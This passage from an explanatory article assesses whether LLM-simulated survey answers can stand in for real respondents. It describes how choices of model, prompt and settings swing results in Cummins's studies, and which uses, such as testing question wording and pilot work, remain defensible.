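All of these models are now old. The published version, *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?* (2026), kept the first and third tests and applied them to nine models, some with further training or with example answers in the prompt. Again, none passed in full. A pass would show only that a simulation is worth testing properly against people, since a model can be consistent, stable and unsurprising and still be wrong.

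### The researcher's choice of model and prompt

A simulation may also look good because the researcher tried several versions and kept the best. Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, measured how much such choices matter. The first of two studies simulated 85 people's answers to two questionnaires, one on whether people get what they deserve and one on feelings towards Black and White Americans. Cummins varied the model, its randomness or reasoning setting, the personal details in the prompt, and whether the questions were asked together or separately. These choices gave 252 defensible versions.

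The correlation between scores on the two questionnaires was 0.26 among the real people and ranged from −0.40 to 0.78 across versions of the simulation. The closest version gave 0.24, but raising only its randomness setting changed the result to −0.18. Versions that ranked people more accurately on one of the questionnaires tended to be worse at estimating this correlation, so no version was best on every measure.

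Part of this could be chance, as 85 people is a small sample. When Cummins split the real people into random halves, the correlations in the two halves typically differed by 0.24. The second study used 500 people to repeat the test in which Argyle and colleagues predicted each of a person's survey answers from the others. Their simulation had reproduced the pattern of relationships between answers with a correlation of 0.72. Across the 53 versions that produced usable results, Cummins found correlations from 0.23 to 0.84. The best version in this study was among the weaker ones at estimating the correlation in the first.

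Cummins recommends stating the criterion for success in advance, reporting results for all plausible versions, and choosing a version on one part of the human data before testing it on another. In the first study, the version chosen this way was off by 0.003 on the half used to choose it and by 0.381 on the other half. In the larger study, performance dropped only slightly, from 0.877 to 0.804.

If the researcher picks a poor version of the simulation before seeing the human answers, prediction-powered inference still removes its bias, but the estimate is less precise. If the researcher picks the version that best fits the same 200 people used for the correction, the gap between simulated and human answers will look smaller and steadier than it is, and the estimate will seem more certain than it should.

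### Uses that survive

Simulated opinions are safest to use when real people's answers come later and can expose the simulation's mistakes. Wang and colleagues still see a use for twins in suggesting hypotheses and developing questionnaires, even though those twins barely reduced the amount of human data needed. Hullman and colleagues likewise accept simulation for planning a study that people will then complete.

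Simulated answers can help researchers prepare a survey even if they aren't true of anyone. The clearest case is drafting and testing questions. If simulated residents disagree about whether "the centre" includes the railway station, the council can fix the wording before any resident sees it. Simulated answers can also show that a follow-up question goes to the wrong people, or give a researcher data to practise the analysis on.

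Using simulations in pilot work to decide what to study is riskier. Hullman and colleagues cite a replication of 156 experiments in which models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects found in people. But the models also produced significant effects in up to 83% of the cases where people had shown none, so a positive result from such a simulation is little evidence that the effect is real. Simulations also tend to exaggerate effects, so they may be better for ranking versions of a message than for predicting how well any of them will work, though the ranking will still be rough.

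Simulations can also suggest viewpoints that a questionnaire has missed. If the council's draft covers only traffic, exemptions and spending, S4 is a reason to add a question about shops. Residents' answers will then show how common the worry is, and if nobody shares it, the only harm is one unnecessary question. An objection that appears in no simulation is harder to catch, and Hullman and colleagues warn that researchers may come to believe they have explored every possibility when they have explored only those a model suggests. The council should therefore keep an open question in the survey so that residents can raise points missing from both the draft and the simulations.
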